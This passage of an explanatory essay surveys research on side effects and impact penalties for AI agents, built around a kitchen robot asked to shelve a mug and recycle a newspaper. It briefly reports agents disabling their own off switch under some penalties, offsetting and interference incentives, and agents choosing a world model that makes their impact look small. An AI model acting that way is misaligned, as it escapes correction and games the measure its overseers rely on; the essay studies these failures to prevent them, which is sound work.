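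The robot could return the chair to its present place, in front of the shelf, or to its place in the photograph, 40 cm away. "Restore" refers to the state of the world when the agent receives the command, which favours the present place. But there is an exception for changes the goal requires. On a literal reading of the photograph, the goal includes the chair's photographed position, so the chair has to move and "restore" no longer applies to it. The constraint therefore can't settle whether the owner asked for the chair to be moved. The robot has to learn that from the owner or from evidence about what the owner wants.

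The owner asked only about the mug and the newspaper, so the robot should return the chair to its present place, where somebody put it after the owner took the photograph. An argument for using the place in the photograph instead is that the robot has to move the chair anyway, and the shelf would be easier to reach afterwards. If the owner had asked to be able to reach the mug, the present place would conflict with the goal, and the chair should stay clear of the shelf. A wrong choice wouldn't be serious, because anyone can push a chair 40 cm. The photograph is more useful as a fallback if, for example, somebody puts a heavy box where the chair stood, because it shows another place where the chair has been.

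Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent's actions change the world. If the owner takes the chair to the table to sit down while the robot is busy with the newspaper, a strict reading of restore would still require the robot to return it to the shelf. They don't solve this, and they warn that an agent told to clean up after other people might start tidying while someone is still working.

### Planning for the fewest changes

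Someone has to write the constraints, and a list that omits the vase won't protect it. Klassen and colleagues avoid the list by having the planner compare plans. Their simplest objective is a fluent-preserving plan, where a "fluent" is a fact that can change. Of all the plans that achieve the goal, it leaves the fewest facts changed, not counting those the goal mentions.

An ordinary planner that minimises cost can find the plan with the fewest side effects if the problem is rewritten to include an extra action, *end*, which the planner can take only after achieving the original goal. After *end*, it must tick off every fact that the goal doesn't mention. Ticking off a changed fact costs 1, and every other action, including ticking off an unchanged fact, costs 0. The lowest-cost plan therefore has the fewest side effects, but it may be very slow to carry out because detours add no cost.

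Two other objectives build on their alternative definition of a side effect, which counts only harm to other agents' goals. A goal-preserving plan minimises

Σ w(h) × [h is no longer achievable]

where each h is a goal that some other agent might have, w(h) is its weight, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. To compute it, the planner copies the state that its plan would leave behind, tries out each of the other agents' goals from that state, and pays w(h) for each goal it gives up on. A policy-preserving plan also counts cases where the goal is still achievable but the other agent's existing way of achieving it no longer works. If the robot left the chair in the kitchen doorway, the owner could still get out by moving it, but could not simply walk out as usual.

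Klassen and colleagues tried these objectives on a wildlife problem of their own and on problems adapted from standard planning tests. This table adds up their results for ten problems, with 52 pairs of a goal and a way of achieving it, and 27 goals of other agents.

| Type of plan | Unrequested facts changed | Existing ways blocked (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77 | 40 | 6 |
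| Fluent-preserving | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | Not reported | 11 | Not reported |
| Goal-preserving | Not reported | Not reported | 1 |

Reducing the number of changed facts helped the other agents only a little. In the wildlife problem, a robot truck leaks oil in every cell it crosses, and animals can't enter those cells. The fluent-preserving plan cut the number of changed facts from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' possible goals, while the goal-preserving plan blocked one. Klassen and colleagues caution that the numbers depend heavily on the problems chosen. They also wrote the lists of goals by hand, and a household robot would need such a list for everyone in the house.

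The computation was also slow. Standard planning took about half a second on each of the ten problems, and the alternatives took between 4.9 and 97.2 seconds. Adding irrelevant objects, which fill a real kitchen, made it much slower. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one storage problem, the time to find a fluent-preserving plan rose from 7 to 163.5 seconds.

All three objectives consider only the state after the plan has ended. Klassen and McIlraith point out that this can miss something important, with the example of an agent that leaves the house door open while it goes shopping and locks it on its return. They define another objective that adds up the distance from the starting state after every action:

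Σᵢ d(sᵢ, s₀)

The kitchen robot has to open the front door to take out the newspaper. With this sum, it would do better to close the door before turning to the mug. Klassen and McIlraith did not work out how to compute such plans.

### Two plans for the same request

In plan A, the robot drags the chair aside and leaves it there, pushes the vase out of the way to reach the mug, puts the mug on the shelf and takes out the newspaper. In plan B, it lifts the chair aside, reaches around the vase, puts the mug on the shelf, puts the chair back and takes out the newspaper. Suppose the robot's model contains eight facts.

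| Fact | At the start | After plan A | After plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the shelf (requested) | False | True | True |
| Newspaper in the outside bin (requested) | False | True | True |
| Mug on the table | True | False | False |
| Newspaper on the table | True | False | False |
| Chair in front of the shelf | True | False | True |
| Vase in its place | True | False | True |
| Floor unscratched | True | False | True |
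| Vase intact | True | True | True |
| **Unrequested facts changed** | | **5** | **2** |

A fluent-preserving planner chooses plan B. Two of the changes it counts, the mug and the newspaper leaving the table, follow from the request, so they add two to every successful plan's total and don't affect the choice. The robot can avoid the other three: the scratches, the moved vase and the failure to put the chair back.

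Plan B ranks higher only because the model includes the right facts. Without a fact for scratches, dragging the chair would look as good as lifting it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect this problem to matter more when planners learn their models from data, since the people who set the goals may not know which facts the model contains. But a learned model with a large vocabulary could help, because it might include side effects nobody had thought of.

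### Authorising the smallest set

These ideas suggest authorising only the smallest set of extra changes that makes the request achievable. The set has to include temporary changes, because the robot needs permission to move the chair even if it puts it back. In the kitchen, this rule permits moving the chair but not pushing the vase or scratching the floor. It also deals with the choice between left and right, since the smallest set contains only one of the two. In the earlier battery tests, it would let the robot use the spare battery if the request included keeping the train running.

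But the rule counts every change equally, however much it matters. Suppose the robot can reach the mug either by moving the chair, a stool and a shopping bag, or by moving the chair and knocking the vase to the floor. The first plan makes three extra changes and the second makes two, so the rule authorises breaking the vase. Counting only the changes that remain at the end would give the right answer here, because the robot can put the stool and the bag back, but it doesn't always work. In one of Klassen and colleagues' problems, the fluent-preserving plan left two unrequested changes, compared with six for the standard plan, but it blocked another agent's goal that the standard plan left achievable.

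The count also depends on how the model divides the world into facts. If the model records whether the chair is in each possible place, moving it changes two facts, because the chair leaves one place and arrives at another. Breaking the vase may change only one. Klassen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to some facts, such as whether a vase is broken. If that fact had a weight of 10 and the others had 1, the robot would move the stool and the bag. Someone then has to choose the weights, which is close to the work the rule was meant to avoid.

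Weights don't help when every successful plan includes a grave change. Suppose the shelf were behind a locked glass door and the robot had no key. The smallest set of extra changes that makes the request achievable would include breaking the glass. Raising the weight of broken glass from 1 to 1,000 would add the same penalty to every successful plan, so the robot would still choose one of them. An owner who asks for a mug to go on a shelf would be astonished to find the door smashed, so necessity can't be enough for permission here. Klassen and McIlraith note that an undesirable landmark may be a reason not to pursue the plan at all, and Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb would rule the plan out if someone had written a constraint for the door. The rule needs a limit on how much harm the extra changes may do, and the robot needs the option to refuse when the smallest set exceeds that limit.

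Suppose the key to the glass door is in a drawer, but the robot's model doesn't include the key. Every plan in the model breaks the glass, so breaking it passes the test for necessity even though it is needless. The test covers only the plans that the model allows, and a planner that stops early may not have found all of those. If it stops after finding three plans that all break the glass, there may still be a fourth that doesn't.

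The mistake is worse if the model contains no successful plan. A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every solution, so when there are no solutions, every fact is a landmark. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* points this out for unsolvable tasks. In the kitchen, "the vase is in the bin" would then count as necessary for putting the mug on the shelf. The robot should therefore check that at least one plan exists before it authorises anything as necessary. If it finds none, it has reason to doubt its model. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) observe in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* that a planner may fail because the task is impossible or because its description is incomplete or incorrect.

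A wrong model can also cause a wrongful refusal. If the model shows the arm fitting between the chair and the shelf, the smallest set won't include moving the chair. The robot will reach for the shelf, find the chair in the way and have no permission to move it.

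## Writing a penalty that spares the requested changes

An authorised set affects what the robot does only if the robot's objective depends on it, usually through the impact penalty. The penalty at step t is λ d(sₜ; s′ₜ), where sₜ is the actual state and s′ₜ the baseline. Researchers have tried several baselines and deviation measures in small simulated worlds, and some made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty.

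### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s′ₜ = s₀. It needs no predictions, but it penalizes the robot for changes that people make. If the owner eats a sandwich that was on the table, the kitchen no longer matches the baseline, and the robot could have kept its penalty down by taking the sandwich away first, which is called interference.

The inaction baseline, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state the world would be in at step t if the agent had done nothing from the start. The owner eats the sandwich in that world too, so the robot gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline keeps penalizing the agent for the results of its own task. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase that will break if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. If it had done nothing, the vase would have broken,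 so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. The kitchen robot might likewise put the mug on the shelf and then return it to the table.

The stepwise inaction baseline, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. To catch delayed effects, the designer compares two inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more. One starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first rollout and survives in the second. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts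 the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalize one action several times and doesn't penalize inaction.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a drawback of penalizing an effect only once. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. With the inaction baseline, the vase is still intact in the comparison state, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

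Victoria Krakovna, writing on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), concludes in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that offsetting is bad when it undoes an effect that is part of the task, like the rescue of the vase from the belt, and good when it undoes anything else, like the open door. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, and the inaction baseline keeps it for both. To do better, the designer has to know which effects belong to the task, and the same difficulty arises with the kitchen robot's photograph.

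### Three deviation measures

The first two measures depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y, and γ a discount factor of at most 1. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where the maximum is over all ways the agent could behave. With γ = 0.99, a state 20 steps away has a reachability of 0.82, and one that the agent can never reach has 0.

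Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

If the robot needs 20 steps to put the chair back, the penalty for moving it is 0.18. With γ = 1, reversible changes have no penalty. An irreversible change has the maximum penalty of 1, so a robot that has already recycled the newspaper can break the vase without increasing its penalty.

Relative reachability looks at every state s in the set S of possible states, and averages the losses:

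d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose a kitchen's state depends only on whether the newspaper and the vase are there, and anything the robot throws out is gone for good. At the start, the robot can reach all four possible states. Without discounting, removing the newspaper puts two of the four out of reach, which gives a deviation of 0.5. Removing the vase instead also gives 0.5, and removing both gives 0.75. The measure now counts the second loss, but it still scores the two objects the same.

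Attainable utility replaces states with a set 𝓡 of reward functions:

d = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

Here Vᵣ(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its goal. Throwing out the vase would lower Vᵣ for any r that rewards arranging flowers in it. Unlike relative reachability, this version also penalizes gains in what the agent can do.

Whether a penalty counts only losses or every change can affect whether an agent resists shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an agent that could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, they found that under both measures the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted every change. However, counting every change also discourages improvements.

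### What the agents did in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination in worlds made of a few squares. One was the belt with the vase. In another, a belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walked to a goal square, which it could reach just as fast without touching the dish. In the third, a box blocked the agent's way. If the agent took the short route, it pushed the box into a corner and could never move it out. If it took a slightly longer route, it could still move the box afterward.

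| Test | Bad behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase on a belt | Puts the vase back | All pass | Most versions fail | All pass |
| Box | Pushes the box into the corner | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

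On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the belt vase. It mostly left the dish alone and kept the vase off the belt, so the penalties caused most of the interference and nearly all the offsetting. The unreachability penalty measured against the starting state passed the sushi test only because the belt kept moving. The agent could never get back to the start, so the penalty was always 1 and had no influence on its choices. In the box test, either push was strictly irreversible because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty was therefore the same for both pushes, and the agent took the short route.

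Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline also passed if it counted only losses, because that version does not penalize taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible. These are best-case results, because the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best by the designer's true criteria, which the agent could not see. None of the three tests resembles the door example, where the stepwise baseline would have failed.

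### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent an extra reward for keeping such tasks possible:

extra reward = λ D(s) Σᵢ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s, and F(i) is the probability that i is the next task. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and all of these tasks are equally likely.

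On its own, this reward encourages interference, because once a person has eaten the sushi, nobody can do a task that needs it. The paper defines the problem precisely. Set the task reward to zero, and there is an interference incentive if some behaviour earns more extra reward than the default, such as doing nothing. To remove it, the method imagines a second agent that has followed the default from the start and is now in state s′. It then replaces γ^Nᵢ(s) with

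γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

so the real agent gets credit for a task only at the pace of the slower of the two. If the sushi would have been eaten anyway, saving it earns nothing. The researchers prove that this removes the interference incentive in deterministic worlds, where the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

The table gives the average number of bad events per episode. In this version of the vase test, the vase stands on the agent's shortest path. In the coin tests, the agent collects coins and can wedge boxes against walls to reach them faster.

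| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with default, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no default, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
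| Future tasks with default, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent rewarded for being able to return to the start lost that reward whatever it did with the boxes. The future-task agent still had a reason to go round them. This helps in the kitchen, where recycling the newspaper should not make the robot careless about everything else. But if all future states are equally likely, being able to read the newspaper later counts as much as being able to put flowers in the vase. The researchers suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback, which would add the missing information about what people want.

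### A larger test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a much bigger test world, built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for making patterns in blue goal cells or for removing red patterns. Green patterns earn nothing and break easily. The measure of side effects is how much the final green patterns differ from what they would have been without the agent.

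Wainwright and Eckersley tried a penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, excluding cells that contained the agent or its goals. In levels where nothing changed by itself, λ = 1 gave the best compromise, though safety was still poor. Higher weights made the agent tend towards doing nothing. In levels with "spawners", which keep producing new living cells at random, the penalty led the agent to destroy the new patterns because that brought the grid closer to its starting state.

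Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in the same world. The agent's reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/|𝓡|) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the value of an action for auxiliary reward i. Surprisingly, one auxiliary reward was enough, and it had nothing to do with the task. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of that number each action would let the agent collect. The agent then trained with the penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

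| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Make patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Make patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

A penalty on any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. With spawners, it usually earned none. Turner and colleagues think one auxiliary reward was enough because breaking patterns lowers the value of many goals at once. The weight still had to be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving when they raised it far enough.

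SafeLife's reward doesn't depend on the green cells, so even a small penalty for disturbing them can be enough to make the agent leave them alone. The kitchen robot's goal distance, however, rewards it for removing the vase. SafeLife would have the same problem if its agent earned points for destroying green patterns as well as red ones, and the penalty somehow had to protect only the green.

### Why no weight separates the newspaper from the vase

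No single weight λ worked when the penalty was λ for each object the robot disturbed, and penalizing only irreversible changes doesn't help. Suppose the robot gains 2 points for each difference it removes and loses 5λ for each irreversible change. Recycling the newspaper and binning the vase both score 2 − 5λ, so the robot does both if λ is below 0.4 and neither if it is above.

More generally, if change i adds bᵢ to the reward and λcᵢ to the penalty, the robot makes it when bᵢ/cᵢ is greater than λ. Choosing λ therefore only sets the ratio above which the robot makes every change. That was enough to tell the omelette from the shortcut through the vase, but in the kitchen the two ratios are equal. They could also be in the wrong order. If the vase takes up more of the image and removing it adds 3 to the reward, then for any λ between 0.4 and 0.6 the robot throws away the vase and leaves the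 newspaper.

None of the three baselines distinguishes the two objects, because both were on the table at the start and would still be there if the robot had done nothing or skipped its last action. Relative reachability gave both a deviation of 0.5. Attainable utility could distinguish them if the designer included rewards for using vases and none for reading newspapers, but a designer who knew to do that could have written the authorised set directly.

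*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an industrial example with the same structure. An AI system runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for output, with a penalty on the mass of waste. The reaction with the least waste may produce mostly poison, while another produces more waste that is harmless. If the penalty weight λ is high, the plant stands idle, and if it is low, the plant may release the poison. Even where a good weight exists, the useful range can be so narrow that a designer who starts high and lowers λ in steps may skip it, going from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

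### Editing the baseline

The remedy is to put the authorised set into the penalty itself. The designer takes an ordinary baseline, here the inaction baseline, and applies the requested changes to it. The edited baseline s̃ is the kitchen as it would be if the robot had done nothing and somebody else had carried out the request. The mug is on the shelf and the newspaper is gone, while the vase and the chair are where they stand now. The robot then minimises

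J = Σᵢ (zᵢ − gᵢ)² + λ d(s; s̃)

The sum covers only the requested features in the authorised set, the mug and the newspaper. Here s is the predicted state, zᵢ is a feature of the predicted outcome, and gᵢ is the same feature in the goal image. If d is the squared difference between features and the designer edits the starting state instead, the formula is a weighted version of the composite goal, which took its marked features from the photograph and the rest from the kitchen.

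In the two-fact kitchen, the edit changes relative reachability as follows.

| State of the kitchen | Deviation from the ordinary baseline | Deviation from the edited baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and vase both there | 0 | 0 |
| Newspaper gone, vase there | 0.5 | 0 |
| Newspaper there, vase gone | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both gone | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the simple scoring, removing the newspaper now earns 2 with no penalty, so it scores 2. The vase earns nothing and still incurs a penalty of 5λ, so it scores −5λ. The edits to the goal distance and the baseline have separate effects, so it helps to consider each edit alone.

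| What the designer edits | Newspaper | Vase | Weights that give the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 − 5λ | 2 − 5λ | None |
| The goal distance only | 2 − 5λ | −5λ | Between 0 and 0.4 |
| The baseline only | 2 | 2 − 5λ | Above 0.4 |
| Both | 2 | −5λ | Any above 0 |

The weight still sensibly sets how much risk to the vase the robot will accept to fetch the newspaper. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of knocking the vase over while fetching it. The expected score is 2 − 0.5λ, so the robot will leave the newspaper if λ is above 4.

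This objective combines published parts, but none of the works it draws on tested it in this form. The closest is Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife penalty, which leaves out the goal cells. However, that penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, and the colours of the cells tell the agent what the designer wants. Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. That would stop the robot from taking the mug back off the shelf, but it would also accept every other change the robot had made by then, including moving the chair. Lindner and colleagues propose a baseline that uses a causal graph, a map of what causes what, to find the consequences of the goal state. The agent may not undo those consequences but may undo other effects.

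The edited baseline treats offsetting the same way. When the designer applies "the vase is off the belt" and lets the consequences follow, the edited baseline contains an intact vase, so putting the vase back on the belt raises the penalty. Nobody asked for the front door to be open, so it is closed in the edited baseline and the robot has a reason to close it. The designer has to let the consequences follow, because changing only the vase's position in the inaction baseline would produce a broken vase beside the belt.

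The robot is allowed to move the chair, but the request doesn't specify where the chair should end up, so the edited baseline leaves it in front of the shelf. This gives the robot a reason to put the chair back, much as the restore constraint did, provided the measure penalizes reversible changes. Undiscounted reachability doesn't give it that reason, because it adds no penalty as long as the robot could still put the chair back.

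### When a requested change reduces future options

Recycling the newspaper stops anyone from reading it. An ordinary penalty counts that loss, but a penalty measured against the edited baseline doesn't, because the baseline already includes it. Only effects that follow from the request are exempt. If the robot burned the newspaper in the sink, the scorch marks would still count.

But the edit also shrinks the penalty for accidental damage. In the table for the two-fact kitchen, the penalty for throwing out the vase is 0.25 with the edited baseline, half of what it was before. The robot can reach only two of the four states from that baseline, so it has fewer to lose. A more drastic request shrinks the penalty further. Suppose the owner asks the robot to lock the kitchen on its way out and hand over the key. If the model has 1,000 states and the robot can reach only one of them from the locked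 kitchen, the penalty for breaking the vase beforehand is 1/1,000.

One fix is to divide by the number of states the edited baseline can reach instead of the number of all states. The penalty for the vase is then 0.5 in the two-fact kitchen and 1 in the locked one. Another fix is to measure what the owner can still do, since the owner has the key, but the designer then needs a list of things the owner might want.

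### When somebody else changes the scene

Suppose the owner puts a cup on the table while the robot is outside with the newspaper. If the baseline is an edited starting state, the cup counts as a deviation, and the robot may clear it away as the SafeLife agent cleared the new patterns. The inaction baseline avoids this in principle, because the owner would have put the cup there even if the robot had done nothing. In practice the robot cannot simulate the owner, so it would have to watch for changes it didn't cause and copy them into the baseline.

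Deciding who caused a change can be difficult. If the owner moves a stool because the robot is in the way, the stool would not have moved in a world without the robot. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact penalties, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that undoing an old change can cause severe harm if other people have since made decisions that depend on it. If the owner has put a bag of shopping where the chair used to stand, putting the chair back means moving the bag. Naiff and Goel therefore think a little short-term offsetting is desirable, and long-term offsetting much less so.

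The hardest case involves an object in the authorised set. Suppose the owner picks up the newspaper and starts to read. The edited baseline still has no newspaper in it, so taking the newspaper out of the owner's hands scores 2, whatever the value of λ. Permission to change an object should therefore lapse when a person does something with it that doesn't fit the request. But if the owner only lifted the newspaper to wipe the table, this rule would make the robot leave it behind, which is a wrongful refusal.

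### When the authorised set is wrong

Suppose the robot wrongly puts the vase in the authorised set. The edited baseline then has no vase, and throwing it out scores 2. With an ordinary penalty and λ = 1, the same act would have scored −3. The edit has removed the vase's protection, and raising λ cannot restore it. If the owner takes the vase out of the bin and puts it back on the table, the goal distance goes up again, so the robot has a reason to throw it out a second time. If the penalty counts every difference from the edited baseline, it goes up too and gives the robot another reason to throw the vase out.

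Raising the weight doesn't fix the opposite error either. If the newspaper is missing from the set, recycling it earns nothing and incurs a penalty of 5λ, so a higher weight makes the robot less likely to recycle it. With a starting-state baseline, the robot might even bring the newspaper back in after someone else had carried it out.

Keeping a small penalty on authorised changes that are irreversible makes mistakes easier to correct, though it doesn't prevent them. If the penalty is 5μ, with μ = 0.04, removing an object permanently scores 1.8 and removing it reversibly scores 2. A robot that wrongly thinks the owner wants the vase gone would then put it in a cupboard if it could. It would put the newspaper in the outside bin, where the owner can get it back until the next collection. μ has to stay below 0.4, or the robot will refuse authorised changes that can't be made reversibly.

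### General objections to impact penalties

Lindner and colleagues raise several objections that apply to the edited baseline as well, since it starts from an ordinary one.

Doing nothing is not always safe. If the agent is driving a car on a motorway, the inaction baseline includes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that an agent driving on a winding road therefore isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have led to a crash anyway. An expert can write a safer default, such as following the road, but that takes work for every new task and isn't always possible. The kitchen robot is usually safe when it stands still, but not if it has left a tap running.

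Rollouts have a related fault in that they assume the agent does nothing after its current action, so an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing. A robot lifting the vase out of the way would be penalized for every future in which it never puts the vase down. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating what the agent intends to do next. This suits the kitchen example better, but the penalty then depends on the plan it is meant to evaluate.

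In a chaotic world, even ordinary movements eventually change almost everything, so a precise comparison with the baseline makes every action's effect look enormous. A robot with a better model of the world would predict more of these effects and might not move at all. Comparing coarser features helps somewhat. Another option is to compare probabilities instead of single futures, so that disturbances the agent didn't cause average out. Wainwright and Eckersley did something similar to score side effects, sampling 1,000 states with the agent's actions and 1,000 without. They used the measure only for scoring and warned against training on it.

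The most important objection here is that impact measures don't account for value. They penalise harmless and even welcome changes, so an agent that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would have a reason not to use it. Attainable utility can account for values through its reward functions, but someone then has to write those functions correctly, which is the difficulty the penalty was meant to avoid. The edited baseline requires less judgement, because the authorised set only has to list what this request allows. Outside that set, it doesn't account for value any more than other penalties do, and it may penalise a broken vase no more than a broken jam jar.

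Naiff and Goel also object that the agent uses its own model of the world to work out both the baseline and the deviation, so it has an incentive to adopt whatever model makes its impact look small. The kitchen robot, for example, could adopt a model in which the vase was already cracked. With the edited baseline, a robot that helps decide what the owner requested can also lower its penalty by concluding that the owner requested more. The reward for matching the photograph should therefore not influence the choice of the authorised set.

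## Deciding whether to act, hold back or ask

To edit the baseline, the robot must decide yes or no on every difference, but it has only probabilities. From the kitchen's history, it might estimate a 0.68 chance that the owner wants the newspaper gone. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Comparing the expected losses

Let p be the probability that the owner requested a change, B the loss if the robot leaves a requested change undone, and H the harm if it makes an unrequested one. Acting is a mistake only if the owner didn't request the change, so its expected loss is (1 − p)H. Holding back is a mistake only if the owner did, so its expected loss is pB. The robot should act when

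(1 − p)H < pB

Adding pH to both sides gives H < p(B + H), so the robot should act when

p > H / (B + H)

If making an unrequested change is as bad as failing to make a requested one, the threshold for acting is a 0.5 probability that the change was requested. If making an unrequested change is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9.

Suppose the robot can ask the owner, who answers correctly. Each question causes a loss of c in time and annoyance, but the robot then does the right thing, so c is its only loss. It should ask when c is less than both (1 − p)H and pB, and otherwise choose the option with the smaller expected loss. Here are the results for three objects with B = 1 and c = 0.35. All values are illustrative.

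| Object | p | H | Loss from acting | Loss from holding back | Loss from asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Act |
| Newspaper | 0.68 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.35 | Ask |
| Vase | 0.30 | 50 | 35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Hold back |

If the robot could not ask, it would remove the newspaper, though the margin over leaving it is only 0.04. It should leave the vase without asking, even though it is far from certain what the owner wants, because an owner who wanted the vase gone can still get rid of it tomorrow.

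Asking is the best choice when p lies between c/B and 1 − c/H. That range is 0.35 to 0.825 for the newspaper and 0.35 to 0.993 for the vase. For the mug, the lower limit (0.35) is above the upper limit (0.30), so asking is never the best choice.

### Why one threshold does not fit every object

A single cutoff for all objects fails here for much the same reason that no single λ worked in the impact penalty. The formula gives a threshold of 0.33 for the mug, 0.67 for the newspaper and 0.98 for the vase. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the owner has had the vase for years, which raises p to 0.81. With a cutoff of 0.67 for everything, it throws the vase away, although by its own estimate the expected loss is 9.5. A cutoff of 0.98 protects the vase but leaves the mug on the table. A robot that takes the size of the harm into account would ask about the vase at p = 0.81, so the owner would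 have to answer a question but would keep the vase.

### How errors add up, and which differences belong together

A real kitchen may differ from a photograph in many more than four ways. If there are 20 differences and the robot judges each correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets the whole scene right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 95%, it would have to judge each difference correctly about 99.7% of the time.

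The 36% figure assumes that the robot's mistakes are independent. If they always occurred together, the robot would get everything right 95% of the time and everything wrong otherwise, but it would still average one mistake per scene. The chance of a perfect scene also doesn't reflect the difference between misplacing a mug and putting a vase in the bin. The sum of the expected losses is therefore a better guide.

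Judging linked differences one at a time can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the newspaper lies on the table as ten loose sheets, and the owner wants either all of them gone or none. If B and H are divided equally among the sheets, removing one sheet has an expected loss of 0.064 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.068. Both are far below the 0.35 loss from asking a question, so the robot removes each sheet without asking, for a total expected loss of 0.64. If it treats the sheets as one newspaper, it asks once and loses only 0.35.

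The chair is linked to the mug in a different way, because the robot has to move the chair to put away the mug. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.1 chance that the owner wants the chair moved, with H = 0.3. If it judges the chair alone, moving it has an expected loss of 0.27 and leaving it 0.10, so the robot leaves the chair and can't put the mug on the shelf. If it judges the chair and mug together, moving both has an expected loss of 0.295 and leaving both 1.05, so it moves both.

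The robot can also combine questions into one interruption. The vase did not justify an interruption of its own, but if the robot is already asking about the newspaper, also asking about the vase might add a penalty of only 0.10, which is less than the 0.30 the robot expects to lose by leaving the vase without asking.

### Choosing questions about side effects

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, studied a robot that doesn't know which side effects its user would mind. The robot divides the features of its surroundings into free (it may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown, and it treats unknown features as locked until the user gives permission. In the rule above, this sets H so high that only certainty justifies acting. The robot may then have only a slow plan, or none, so it has reason to ask. But Zhang and colleagues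 rejected asking about every unknown feature as "unbearably tedious" for the user.

The method first rules out questions about features that the robot would not change under any combination of answers. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, boxes and doors. It first plans as if it could change everything and finds that it would cross the carpet, so the carpet goes on its list of things to ask about. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, adds whatever the new plan would change to the list, and continues until nothing new appears. One of the boxes stays unchanged in all of these plans, so the robot never needs to ask about it.

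The robot may then ask a single question about k of the remaining features. Let u(q, C) be the value of the best safe plan after the robot has asked about the set q, if C is the set of features that the user really doesn't mind changing. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)]

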